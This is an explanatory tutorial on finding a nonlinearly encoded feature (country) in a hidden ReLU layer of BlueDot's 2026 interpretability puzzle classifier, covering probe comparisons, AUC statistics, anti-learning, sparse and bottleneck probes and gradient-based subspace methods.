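# Finding a nonlinearly encoded feature in a hidden ReLU layer: how to identify it, read its geometry and confirm the reading

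## What it means for a hidden layer to encode a feature nonlinearly

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a sentence, into predictions through a series of layers, each of which transforms one list of numbers into another. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, is largely about how hidden layers represent the information that the predictions depend on. A layer often represents a property of the input as a direction, so that inputs with the property lie further along it than inputs without. Some properties can't be picked out by any single direction because the layer represents them as a shape such as a band, a ring or a curve, though later layers still recover them with little error. Finding such a property and working out its shape takes somewhat different tools from the usual ones.

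### Layers, features and probes

In a ReLU network, each hidden layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a list of learned constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

The replacement step is called the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, which can rotate and stretch data but cannot fold it. Each number in h belongs to one unit of the layer, and the whole list h is the activation vector for that input. A layer of 64 units gives every input an activation vector of 64 numbers, which is a point in a 64-dimensional space.

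Here, a feature is a yes/no property of the input, such as whether a sentence mentions a food. A layer represents a feature linearly if there are a direction w and a threshold t such that the dot product w·h exceeds t for inputs that have the feature and falls below t for inputs that lack it. Geometrically, a flat boundary separates the two groups. Bau (2026) gave a class much the same definition, but added that people use the term more loosely in practice, calling a property linearly readable when the threshold gives the right answer 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

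Researchers test for linear representation with probes. *IOAI Philippines 2026 NLP Lecture* (2026) defines a probe as a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model, whose weights are fixed. A linear probe learns one direction and one threshold. A quadratic probe may also use squares and products of the activations, and a small neural network can learn more complicated boundaries. If a linear probe fails and a more flexible one succeeds, the layer contains the information in a form that can't be recovered from a single direction.

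A common measure of a probe's performance is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen input with the feature higher than a randomly chosen input without it. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC does not depend on where one places the threshold.

### The BlueDot puzzle

The running example is *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a public competition run in 2026 by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. BlueDot trained a small text classifier and told entrants that, after a particular layer, seven of its eight features were encoded linearly and one was not.

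The classifier has two parts. The first is MiniLM, a small pre-trained language model that is kept frozen. It converts a sentence into a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages these vectors into a list of 384 numbers. The second part is a five-layer ReLU network that takes the 384 numbers and produces eight outputs, one for each feature: whether the text contains a number, is a question, mentions a colour, mentions a food, expresses positive sentiment, mentions a country, names a person, or mentions a part of the body. Each output is a separate probability, and the eight need not sum to one because a text can have more than one feature. For example, "Should I eat pizza?" is a question and also mentions a food.

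BlueDot set three tasks:

1. Identify which of the eight features the layer does not represent linearly.
2. Describe the geometric structure that the model uses for it, and show the analysis behind the description.
3. Train a new model that encodes this feature, or another one, in a more interesting way. Entrants had to define and defend "more interesting" themselves.

Layer L, BlueDot's name for the layer in question, has 64 units, and the activations of interest are those after its ReLU. Entrants use different names for it. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, a public solution, calls it h2. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature*, by an entrant who received an honourable mention, calls it both "hidden2" and "the output of the third ReLU". Other solvers call it the second hidden layer. These names all refer to the same layer, and they are consistent if the count starts at zero. The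 network has five linear layers, and the fifth produces the answers directly, so there are four ReLU outputs, h0 to h3, of which h2 is the third. This numbering is an inference from the layer counts, but *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* supports it by giving the route from layer L to the answers as hidden2, hidden3 and then the logits (the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities), which leaves exactly one hidden layer after layer L.

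The nonlinear feature is country. BlueDot lists the winners and more than a hundred named entrants with correct submissions but does not publish the solution, so this answer comes from the entrants' own analyses, which agree. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* reports that a linear probe for country drops to chance at layer L, while a small neural network still recovers the feature there. Other entrants, including a prize-winner, trained their own probes and also identified country. Anyone with the model can repeat the comparison, so a shared error seems unlikely.

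The network encodes country nonlinearly at layer L but linearly in the layers on either side. Its final step computes each output from h3 with one direction and one threshold, so a network that classifies country well must have country in linear form by h3, whatever it does earlier. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* finds that country is linear at h3 and also at h1.

### Four points on a line

A feature can be fully present in a hidden layer even though a linear probe cannot detect it. As a toy example, suppose one axis through the activation space carries information about both food and country, and sentences fall at only four equally common positions along it.

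| Example sentence | Food | Country | Position x | Absolute value of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train was late." | no | no | −3 | 3 |
| "She grew up in Peru." | no | yes | −1 | 1 |
| "We ate noodles in Japan." | yes | yes | +1 | 1 |
| "The soup was cold." | yes | no | +3 | 3 |

The two food points are positive, so a threshold at zero separates them from the rest. Country depends on |x|, the distance from zero, which is 1 for sentences that mention a country and 3 for sentences that do not. The rule "|x| below 2" therefore classifies all four points correctly. This is a magnitude code, in which the absolute value of a projection, not its sign, carries the feature. The single axis holds two independent features without interference.

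No threshold on x itself can do the same for country. The two country points lie between the other two, so any threshold that puts both country points on one side puts one of the others there too. The AUC confirms this. With x as the score, the country points, −1 and +1, each score higher than −3 but lower than +3. The country point therefore scores higher in two of the four possible pairs of a country and a non-country point, which gives an AUC of 0.5. With −|x| as the score, the country point scores higher in all four pairs, and the AUC is 1.

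Accuracy is a less reliable guide than AUC. The threshold "country if x is above −2" classifies three of the four points correctly, which gives 75 per cent accuracy on an axis where the AUC is 0.5. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, will not find that threshold. The country labels are symmetric about zero, so any nonzero weight on x makes the fit worse. The best fit ignores x and gives every sentence a probability of one half.

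*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* says linear probes fail at layer L because sentences with and without a country have the same mean, with the first group sandwiched inside the second. In the toy example both means are zero. Equal means do rule out perfect separation by a flat wall, because if all the country points were on one side and all the others on the other, the two means would be on opposite sides too. A wall can still do better than chance, as the cut at −2 does.

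A slightly nonlinear probe can read country from x. The square of x is 1 for country sentences and 9 for the rest, so a probe with access to x² needs only a threshold at 5. Country can also be read from x if we know whether the sentence mentions food. Among sentences without food, those with a country lie to the right of those without one, while among sentences with food they lie to the left. Because the direction for country reverses between the two groups, *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* describes the code as an XOR with food (XOR, "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two yes/no features is true).

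The positions in the table can be negative, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number, because the axis can be a direction that gives negative weights to some units. The centre of the code can also lie anywhere. One unit with the outputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 holds the same arrangement centred at 4 instead of zero, and the feature then depends on the distance from 4. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* shifts the centre in this way when it builds its own curved codes after a ReLU. It adds a positive offset so that a shape with positive and negative coordinates fits into activations that are never negative.

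Magnitude codes also occur outside this puzzle. A 2023 challenge used an image classifier whose labels depended, according to *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, on how similar each image was to a fixed picture of the digit 1. Class 1 contained the roughly 17,000 images most like the picture and the roughly 14,000 most like its inverse, while class 0 contained the 29,000 or so in between. Inside the network, one group of units detected the picture and another detected its inverse. The label in that challenge was itself a band on the similarity scale, so a nonlinear step was a natural thing for the network to learn. In the BlueDot case, nothing about the meaning of "mentions a country" calls for a band, and the neighbouring layers encode the feature without one.

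### From a line to a plane

The same idea extends to more dimensions. Take two axes with coordinates u and v and a centre at (a, b). The distance of a point from the centre is

r = √((u − a)² + (v − b)²)

If sentences with a country have small r and sentences without one have large r, the first group forms a disc and the second a ring around it. This is a radial code, which encodes the feature as distance from a centre in a plane or a larger subspace. A magnitude code is the one-dimensional case, where the disc becomes a segment and the ring becomes the stretches on either side of it. Either class can be the outer one.

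Radial and magnitude codes are easy to confuse in practice. If a disc inside a ring is projected onto any line through the centre, the disc becomes a segment in the middle with much of the ring on either side, which looks a lot like the toy example. But the ring points directly above or below the disc also land in the middle segment, where they look like country sentences. A band on one axis will therefore describe a true disc fairly well, with some errors, which may be few if the ring has few points there. Entrants have described country at layer L both as a band along one axis and as a bullseye in a plane, and only measurement can show how far the two descriptions differ.

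A feature can be linear even when the activations lie on a curved surface, because linearity depends on how the classes are positioned relative to each other. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* gives an example in which every activation vector lies on a sphere, with the country sentences around the north pole and the others around the south pole. A flat cut through the equator separates the classes, so the representation is linear. The same write-up gets a nonlinear code by placing one class on an inner sphere and the other on an outer sphere, with both classes spread over every direction.

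### What an analysis has to establish

The analyst first compares probes, which shows quite directly which feature is nonlinear. Finding the feature's shape is harder. A flexible probe can detect country without revealing whether it has learned a band, a disc or several separate clumps, so the analyst has to find the few dimensions that matter and look at how the points lie in them.

A probe can find the shape even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the four-point axis existed in a layer, but another unit held a plain copy of country and the later layers used only that copy. A probe on the axis would find a perfect magnitude code that played no part in the network's predictions, and more probing on that axis would not reveal the problem. An intervention can test whether the network uses the axis. The analyst edits the activation vector, for instance by moving a point from +3 to +1, runs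 the rest of the network, and checks whether the prediction changes from "no country" to "country".

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* follows this order on quite a different model, an image encoder given pictures of a car. The activation vectors for different car positions form a string, with nearby positions next to each other. The researchers treated the string as a hypothesis about how the model represents position. To test it, they fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved activations along the curve to see whether the car in the predicted image also moved.

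## Finding which feature is nonlinear by comparing probes

An analyst can find the nonlinear feature without any idea of its shape. The procedure is to take each feature at each hidden layer, train a linear probe and a more flexible probe on the same activation vectors, and score both on sentences that neither probe saw in training. The probe gap is the difference between the two scores:

probe gap = AUC of the nonlinear probe − AUC of the linear probe

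A large gap between the two probes' scores means that the feature is nonlinear at that layer. If the gap is close to zero and both probes score well, the layer represents the feature linearly. If both score badly, the layer may lack the information, or the probes may be too weak or have too little data.

### The gap at layer L

One entrant in the BlueDot puzzle trained a logistic regression and a small network with one hidden layer for each of the eight features at layer L, with these results:

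| Feature | Linear AUC | Small network AUC | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.487 | 0.987 | 0.500 |
| Each of the other seven | at least 0.995 | at least 0.995 | within 0.001 of zero |

The country result is too large to be noise. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUC on a test set with n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples has mean 0.5 and variance (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋). *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) uses this formula as the test for whether a probe has detected anything. For a balanced test set of 300 sentences, the standard deviation is 0.033. An AUC of 0.487 is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while the gap of 0.500 is about fifteen standard deviations.

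BlueDot had told entrants to expect exactly one nonlinear feature, so one large gap was enough to identify it. An analyst studying an unfamiliar network doesn't know how many features are nonlinear, and testing many features at many layers will produce some apparent effects by chance. When Hai and Li ran families of 24 tests on pure noise at the usual 5 per cent level, without correcting for the number of tests, they got at least one false detection in 83 to 95 per cent of families. Small gaps in a large search need this correction, but a gap of one half does not.

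The flexible probe matters because a linear probe can score low for reasons other than a nonlinear code. Hai and Li trained linear probes to detect demographic markers, such as "man" or "woman", in the hidden states of six language models. When every sentence carried a marker, the AUC was 1.000. When only 30 per cent did and the rest had random labels, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. It fell because most of the sentences had no marker to detect, not because the representation had changed. Under their statistical model, no classifier, linear or not, could have scored above about 0.755. A linear probe on its own can't distinguish this situation from a nonlinear code.

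### The same feature across layers

Another entrant plotted the accuracy of linear probes at each layer. For country, accuracy is 0.99 at h1, 0.43 at h2 (layer L) and 0.96 at h3. At h2, linear probes for every other feature stay above 0.97, and a nonlinear probe recovers country with 0.96 accuracy. An analyst who probed only h1 or h3 would have concluded that the network represents all eight features linearly.

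The curve also gives evidence that doesn't depend on a nonlinear probe. The network computes h3 only from layer L, so h3 cannot contain information about the input that layer L lacks. If a linear probe predicts country from h3 with 96 per cent accuracy, that information must have passed through layer L. This holds because the puzzle network is a plain chain of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a later layer at one token can also use information from earlier layers at other tokens. If linear probe accuracy drops and then recovers at one token position, the information could have come from other tokens.

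### Why equal means defeat a linear probe

Logistic regression turns a score w·h + c into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)), and chooses w and c to minimise the average log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Suppose it starts from the constant answer, with w = 0 and p equal to π, the share of sentences that mention a country. At that point the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

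−π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ is the mean activation vector of the sentences with a country and μ₀ that of the sentences without one. If the two means are equal, the gradient is zero. The log loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in w and c, so a point with zero gradient is its minimum. The constant answer is then the best that logistic regression can do, however differently the two groups spread out around their shared mean. If the means differ at all, some direction improves on the constant, though perhaps only slightly.

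*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper about erasing a concept from a representation so that no linear probe can recover it, proves a more general result. If all classes have the same mean activation vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss and any number of classes. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function over a group of points is at least the function's value at the group's mean. Replacing each activation vector with its class mean therefore cannot raise a linear probe's loss. When the classes share one mean, the probe then receives the same input every time, so its prediction is constant.

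The means at layer L do seem to be close. The entrant who produced the AUC table also assigned each sentence to the class with the nearer mean, which was correct 49.5 per cent of the time. This is consistent with equal means, although a small difference could go undetected if the spread is wide.

A flat boundary can beat chance even when the means are equal, as the hand-placed cut at −2 showed in the four-point example. Logistic regression does not choose that cut because the cut would leave the sentence at +3 far on the wrong side, and the convex loss grows with that distance. A probe that directly minimised the number of errors would choose it and score 75 per cent. Researchers rarely train probes that way because the error count is flat almost everywhere, so it gives no useful gradient.

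So whether a linear probe scores at chance depends on the training loss as well as the geometry. If the country sentences at layer L form a band with roughly equal numbers of other sentences on each side, a linear boundary that separates one outer group from the rest should classify about three quarters of the sentences correctly. A linear boundary could then do better than guessing even though the probe scored 0.43.

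### Accuracies below one half

The reported linear accuracies for country are below the 50 per cent that guessing should give on a balanced feature. The layer-by-layer curve shows 43 per cent at layer L. A third entrant trained a single linear map from layer L to all eight features, using ten random seeds, and got about 44.5 per cent. If a probe also scored 43 per cent on fresh data, reversing its answers would give 57 per cent, and layer L would contain some linear information about country after all.

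The accuracies of 0.43 and 0.445 could be below one half by chance, depending on the size of the test set. Random guessing on n sentences gives an accuracy with standard deviation √(0.25/n). With 300 sentences this is 0.029, so both accuracies are about two standard deviations below one half. With 1,500 sentences it is 0.013, and chance becomes hard to believe. The ten seeds add little evidence because the loss is convex, so fresh starts on the same data lead to much the same solution. Hai and Li measured the effect of a related mistake. When they treated five re-splits of one sample as five independent results, a test meant to give 5 per cent false positives gave 22 to 37 per cent.

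If the two classes have equal means in the population, and nothing else biases the probe, its scores should average near 50 per cent over many fresh datasets rather than below it. The direction it learns comes from sampling noise, so the opposite direction is about equally likely, and reversing the direction turns every right answer into a wrong one. Hai and Li tested their own cross-validation procedure on noise features, with up to 1,000 repetitions per setting, and the mean AUC was within 0.007 of 0.5 in every setting. Cross-validation made individual results more variable, typically by 17 to 31 per cent. However, their noise had the same distribution in both classes, which is a stricter condition than equal means.

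A systematic reversal can appear when the means are equal in the particular sample that the analyst divides up. The four-point example shows it in an extreme form under leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out each point in turn and trains on the rest:

- Hold out +1, a country sentence. The training set now has one country point, at −1, and two others, at −3 and +3. Logistic regression gives +1 a probability below one half and answers "no country", which is wrong.
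- Hold out +3, which has no country. The remaining points at −3, −1 and +1 fit the rule "country if x is above −2" perfectly, and the rule gets +3 wrong.

By symmetry, the probe also gets the other two cases wrong, so it scores zero out of four. The full set is exactly balanced, so removing any point biases the training set against that point's label.

The literature calls this effect anti-learning. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) builds three artificial datasets, one of them with labels made from nested XORs, and varies the number of cross-validation folds from 4 to 256, where 256 means leaving out one example at a time. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the inputs as independent, never scores above 50 per cent on any of them. A small neural network scores above 90 per cent with few folds but well below 50 per cent with many. *Supervised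 Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) reports that models predict cancer stage in unseen patients worse than guessing does, and that inverting their predictions beats every ordinary model tested. It also reproduces the effect on a 12-dimensional problem built from XOR and AND, when the model is trained on only a small part of the data.

This only partly fits layer L. Country and food form an XOR-like pattern there, and the labels are nearly balanced. In one entrant's sample of 1,500 sentences, the four combinations of food and country occur 368, 386, 381 and 365 times. But nearly balanced labels don't guarantee equal activation means in the sample. The entrants who report 0.43 and 0.445 also scored their probes on a separate test set instead of leaving out one sentence at a time. If the training and test sentences are drawn independently, a tilt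 in one set is unrelated to any tilt in the other.

Skew is another possible cause of below-chance accuracy, even without cross-validation. Suppose four country sentences have values of −1, −1, −1 and +5, and four others have values of −3, +1, +1 and +1. The country mean is 0.5 and the other mean is 0, so logistic regression classifies values above a cut near 0.25 as countries. It gets only the two outliers right and scores 25 per cent on its own training data. A few outlying sentences at layer L could have a milder effect of this kind if they made the class means differ slightly in the opposite direction to most of the sentences.

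Training accuracy helps to tell these explanations apart. Skew should bring it below one half too, whereas anti-learning should lower the test accuracy but leave the training accuracy at or above one half. If the low test accuracy is due to luck, it should disappear when new sentences are written and run through the model. Whichever explanation is right, country is still the nonlinear feature, because 0.43 and its reversal, 0.57, are both far below the 0.96 of a nonlinear probe.

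### Whether the probe does the work itself

A flexible probe can compute properties that the network itself never represented. One example is the label "exactly one of food and question is true". Both features are linear at layer L, and if they are independent and balanced, a linear probe for the combined label performs at chance. A small neural network probe could learn to read the two features and combine them. The gap between the two probes would then be nearly 0.5, even though nobody trained the classifier to recognise the combined property.

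The probe could not have built country as the XOR, AND or OR of two other features. The entrant who produced the AUC table compared the country labels with all three combinations of every pair of the other seven features, and the best of the 63 matched 51.2 per cent of the labels. The classifier also predicts country with about 96 per cent accuracy from layer L alone, so its later layers do something equivalent to the nonlinear probe.

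Most models have no such check for an arbitrary property, so researchers use controls instead. The standard one comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that does well on both tasks has low selectivity, and its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the representation.

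Shuffling the labels among sentences is a simpler control, but it tests for leaks between the training and test sets rather than for memorisation. If every test sentence is new, memorised answers don't help, and even a very powerful probe should have an AUC near 0.5. A higher score would point to a leak, such as near-duplicates on both sides of the split. Hai and Li ran 72 such tests with linear probes, kernel probes (which draw curved boundaries from similarities between examples) and small networks. None passed their calibrated threshold for detection, and the largest departure from 0.5 was 0.069. To measure memorisation in the puzzle, an analyst would need random labels that recur, such as one per country name, and test sentences that use the same names in new contexts.

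Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise labels. They do not rule out that the probe itself computes an XOR of two features, because the XOR rule is simple and carries over to new sentences.

### The case for polynomial probes

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) propose restricting which probes an analyst may use. They consider two networks that give identical output scores for every input. The networks' final hidden vectors can still differ, but under mild conditions they are related by an invertible affine map, h′ = Ah + b, because the output weights can compensate for the change. A probe family that describes what the networks have in common should therefore be closed under such maps, meaning that for every probe of h in the family, the family also contains a probe that gives the same answers from h′.

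They also require shallowness, which they define as belonging to a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. Apart from the trivial family that contains only the zero function, the only families that satisfy both conditions are the sets of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-1 case, and quadratic probes are the degree-2 case.

The definition of shallowness is the main reason small neural networks are excluded. A one-hidden-layer network of fixed width satisfies the symmetry condition, since its first layer can absorb A and b just as the output weights do. It fails the other condition because the sum of two such networks generally needs more hidden units than either has. Someone who prefers to limit a probe's capacity in another way, such as with a small width or strong regularisation, need not accept the conclusion.

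The argument is also weaker at a layer such as L, because Lee and Kondor derive the affine symmetry only for the final readout layer and note that middle layers may have other symmetries. At a ReLU layer, reordering the units does not change what the network computes, and neither does multiplying a unit by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. A general rotation is not a symmetry there, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Polynomials are still a sensible way to keep a probe simple at layer L, but the theorem does not give a reason to prefer them to other simple probes.

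Their experiments show that a probe can fail when its polynomial degree is too low. For an XOR-type label hidden in 64 dimensions, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and a full quadratic probe 1.000. They then tested labels that alternate around a circle, a pattern that requires a polynomial of degree N. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance while probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995. A quadratic probe can read country at layer L, but linear and quadratic probes could both fail on a more intricate code, leaving no gap between their scores.

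### When flexible probes gain little

Flexible probes are harder to fit from the same data, and in several 2026 experiments this difficulty outweighed the benefit of flexibility. Hai and Li compared linear probes with kernel probes and small networks on six language models and four kinds of demographic marker, with markers in 10, 30 or 100 per cent of the sentences. This gave 72 settings of 300 sentences each. The median change in AUC relative to the linear probe was −0.068 for the kernel probe and −0.015 for the small network. The kernel probe never gained more than 0.005, while the small network gained more than that in four settings, by at most 0.035. Linear probes detected the marker in 69 settings, kernel probes in 46 and small networks in 53.

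These results are not evidence that nonlinear codes are rare. If the two classes form clusters with the same spread around different means, as the study's model assumes, a linear boundary is the best possible and a flexible probe can't improve on it. With 300 sentences and at least 768 dimensions, the flexible probe can also fit noise in many ways. The study does show that a negative gap can come from a shortage of data.

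Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, used a nonlinear probe to test whether information was missing or just hidden from a linear probe. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and changed one word in a caption, for example from "on" to "beneath". A probe trained on the original captions then had to name the new relation from the vector that summarises the whole caption. Its score was its accuracy minus chance. At the last layer, replacing a linear probe with a network with two hidden layers raised the score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086. At layer 2, the same change raised the score from 0.045 to 0.214, so the nonlinear probe could find more there than the linear one.

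The small gain at the last layer suggests that the summary vector has mostly lost the relation. A linear probe on the vectors of the relation word itself supports this reading, since it scored 0.930, close to the maximum of 0.938. The flexible probe alone would have been weaker evidence. When Garg and Shani gave both kinds of probe plain word counts, which show the changed word directly, logistic regression scored 0.359 on spatial relations and the larger network only 0.218. A probe that misses such directly available information could also miss information encoded in a more complicated way. Garg and Shani do not claim to have ruled out a nonlinear code in every architecture.

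A probe with too much capacity can also overfit and show only part of a real gain. Lee and Kondor trained probes to judge whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using 60 scores from simpler probes on three sizes of the language model Pythia. Agreement depends on a product of two features, so a linear probe should do poorly, and its AUC was between 0.73 and 0.76. A full quadratic probe, which has 1,891 coefficients for 60 inputs, reached 0.82 to 0.87 on test data and at least 0.995 on its training data. A restricted version with a single product of two learned directions reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full probe can express everything the restricted one can, so its lower AUC comes from overfitting.

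In the puzzle, the small network matched logistic regression to within 0.001 on each of the other seven features, which shows that it had enough data. An analyst who finds no gap in an unfamiliar model can run a harder check by training the flexible probe on the XOR of two features that the layer represents linearly. If the probe can't recover the XOR, its failure on other features is not evidence that the layer lacks them.

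## Finding the few dimensions that carry the feature

The small network that recovers country at layer L takes all 64 activations as input, so its success doesn't show which directions in the layer encode the feature. If country depends on only two or three directions, an analyst can project the activation vectors onto them and plot the result. The directions are hard to choose because a shape that is obvious in one plane can be invisible in another.

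### Why principal component analysis can miss the code

Most people start with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA doesn't use the labels, so the directions it finds may not be the ones that matter for country.

Equal class means make this worse. If half the sentences mention a country and both groups have the same mean, the variance along any direction is the average of the two groups' variances. On the axis of the four-point example, the variance is 1 for the country sentences and 9 for the rest, so it is 5 overall. PCA would give the same rank to an axis unrelated to country on which both groups have variance 5.

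Other features also add to the spread. Suppose a second axis puts questions at +4 and all other sentences at −4. Its variance is 16, so it becomes the first principal component. Even on the original axis, food accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance because it moves the mean from −2 to +2, and country accounts for only 1.

All eight features contribute to the spread at layer L, and the entrants' PCA plots varied in usefulness. The entrant who had trained a linear map with ten seeds got a blob with no clear structure. The entrant who produced the AUC table noticed that country sentences lay nearer the centre of the cloud than the others, which was a hint but didn't reveal the feature's shape.

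PCA had kept the information. When the entrant with the AUC table trained a quadratic probe on the first few principal components, the AUC was 0.86 with two components, 0.973 with eight and about 0.99 with twelve, where it levelled off. The two directions of greatest variance therefore hold a good part of the code but not all of it. Another entrant found that 53 of the 64 units output zero for nearly every sentence, so twelve components contain almost everything that varies at this layer, and the levelling-off at twelve does not show that the code needs twelve dimensions.

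### Probes that have to use fewer dimensions

A supervised method uses the country labels to choose the directions. One option is a sparse probe, which pays a penalty for each unit that it uses:

loss = prediction error + λ × number of units used

Gradient descent can't reduce the count directly, so in practice we replace it with a smooth substitute, such as the sum of the absolute weights. A larger λ makes the probe use fewer units. The entrant with the ten-seed linear map trained a nonlinear probe this way and found that seven units predicted country with 96.3 per cent accuracy (±0.5), compared with 96.7 per cent for all 64.

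In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to look for more than 100 features in seven language models. They argue that single units are worth examining after a nonlinearity because a rotation there would change what the layer computes, which makes individual units more likely to be meaningful than arbitrary directions.

However, their procedure would fail on country. Their probes are linear, and to save time they first keep only the units whose class means differ most. If the two classes have equal mean activation vectors, each unit has the same mean in both classes, so this filter would rank the units by noise. They also mention ranking units by their mutual information with the label, which does not have this weakness.

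An exhaustive search is also possible in the puzzle because only 11 of the 64 units are regularly active. There are 330 ways to choose seven units from those 11, compared with about 621 million from all 64, so an analyst could train a small probe on every set.

Seven units put an upper limit of seven on the number of dimensions that country needs. The true number can be lower, because a single direction may combine several units. A bottleneck probe tests this by letting the probe learn its own directions. It has two parts, which the analyst trains together:

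1. A linear projection z = Vᵀh, where V is a 64 × k matrix, reduces the activation vector to k numbers.
2. A small neural network predicts country from those k numbers alone.

The analyst repeats this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when the score no longer improves. The same entrant got the following results:

| Input to the nonlinear probe | Accuracy for country |
|---|---|
| 1 learned direction | 0.947 |
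| 2 learned directions | 0.973 |
| 7 selected units | 0.963 |
| All 64 units | 0.967 |

One direction is nearly enough, but adding a second cuts the error rate from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent. We would expect this from a disc inside a ring viewed edge-on. Other arrangements would also benefit from a second direction, so the scores are better evidence for the number of dimensions than for the shape. The plane's small advantage over all 64 units must come from easier training or chance, since a projection cannot contain more information than the full vector.

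The first part of the probe has to be linear. *Belted and Ensembled Neural Network for Linear and Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2024) describes a related design with a narrow "belt" in the middle, where a whole neural network does the reduction. The belt's width is the number of derived quantities needed for the prediction. For a yes/no feature, one is always enough, because the first network can compute the probability of "yes" and pass it through the belt. We couldn't learn from that width how the points lie in the layer.

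Bottleneck probes can also get stuck at a poor solution, because the loss is not convex when V and the small network are trained together. Different starting points can therefore lead to different planes. Kapla, Fertl and Bura (2021), in *Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks*, trained networks with this architecture on simulated data and found that accuracy was very sensitive to the initial projection. An analyst should try several seeds and choose among the resulting probes using sentences that are not in the final test set.

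### Why the learned plane needs correcting

The two numbers that a bottleneck probe produces are not yet reliable coordinates for a plot. Replacing V by VM, where M is any invertible 2 × 2 matrix, can stretch and skew the picture, but the small network can undo the change in its first layer and make the same predictions. Training therefore does little to make the axes perpendicular or their scales equal.

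In the puzzle, the two learned axes met at 61° and had different lengths. Even if their lengths were equal, plotting them as perpendicular would turn a circle into an ellipse about 1.7 times as long as it is wide. A reader could easily mistake this distortion for a property of the network.

The remedy is to orthonormalise the projection by finding two perpendicular unit vectors that span the same plane. The entrant used the QR decomposition, V = QR, where Q has orthonormal columns and R is a 2 × 2 triangular matrix. The new coordinates are u = Qᵀh. Distances between points in the plot now equal the distances between their projections in the original 64-dimensional space. Kapla and colleagues avoid the problem during training by resetting V to the nearest matrix with orthonormal columns after each update.

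Orthonormalising removes the distortion that the probe introduced, but the resulting geometry is still specific to the weights under study, because the scale of each ReLU unit is arbitrary. Rescaling a unit and adjusting its outgoing weights to match changes distances at that layer without changing any prediction, so a circle in one network can be an ellipse in another that behaves identically.

### The directions to which the network responds

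A bottleneck probe finds a plane from which country can be decoded, but the network may use different directions to compute its output. The network's gradients show more directly which directions it uses. Let f(h) be the country output as a function of the activation vector h at layer L. The gradient ∇f(h) is a list of 64 slopes, one for each unit, and it points in the direction that raises the output fastest for a small change in h. Computing it requires neither labels nor a probe.

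The gradients at different sentences are all parallel if the rest of the network reads the feature along a single direction, but they vary in direction if the feature is nonlinear. For example, if country sentences form a disc inside a ring, the gradient of the country output points roughly towards the centre from every side, so the gradients together span the plane.

The analyst can find that plane as follows:

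1. Run n sentences through the network and record the activation vectors h₁, ..., hₙ at layer L.
2. Compute ∇f(hᵢ) for each sentence by backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients during training.
3. Average the outer products of the gradients with themselves to get a 64 × 64 matrix: G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Find the eigenvectors of G and sort them by eigenvalue.

Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of f along its eigenvector. If a few eigenvalues are large and the others are close to zero, the output depends almost entirely on the few directions with large eigenvalues. In the puzzle, two dimensions held 97.3 per cent of the variation in the gradients. The plane spanned by the top two eigenvectors is called the gradient plane.

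The toy example shows how this differs from PCA. The score f = 5 − x² is positive for the country sentences and negative for the rest. Its gradient is −2x along the first axis and zero along the second, the question axis, which has a variance of 16. The squared slope along the first axis averages 20 over the four positions, so the gradient method picks that axis, which PCA ranked last.

This works in general because of the chain rule. If f depends on h only through a few projections, f(h) = g(Bᵀh), then ∇f(h) = B∇g. Every gradient is a combination of the columns of B, so G contains no direction outside their span. Kapla and colleagues use this result to estimate B from data. They train an ordinary network, then use the top eigenvectors of its gradient matrix as the starting projection for a bottleneck network.

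One of their simulated problems closely resembles a radial code. The response is the squared distance from a centre in three of 20 coordinates, plus noise. With 200 observations, their two-stage method had an average error of 0.122, on a scale where 0 means the correct subspace and 1 means a perpendicular one. An older gradient method based on local linear fits had an error of 0.181. On a harder problem with four relevant directions, the two-stage method's error fell from 0.80 with 128 observations to 0.08 with 8,192, so a poorly estimated plane may just reflect a shortage of data. The puzzle is easier in one respect, because the analyst has the network and can compute its gradients exactly.

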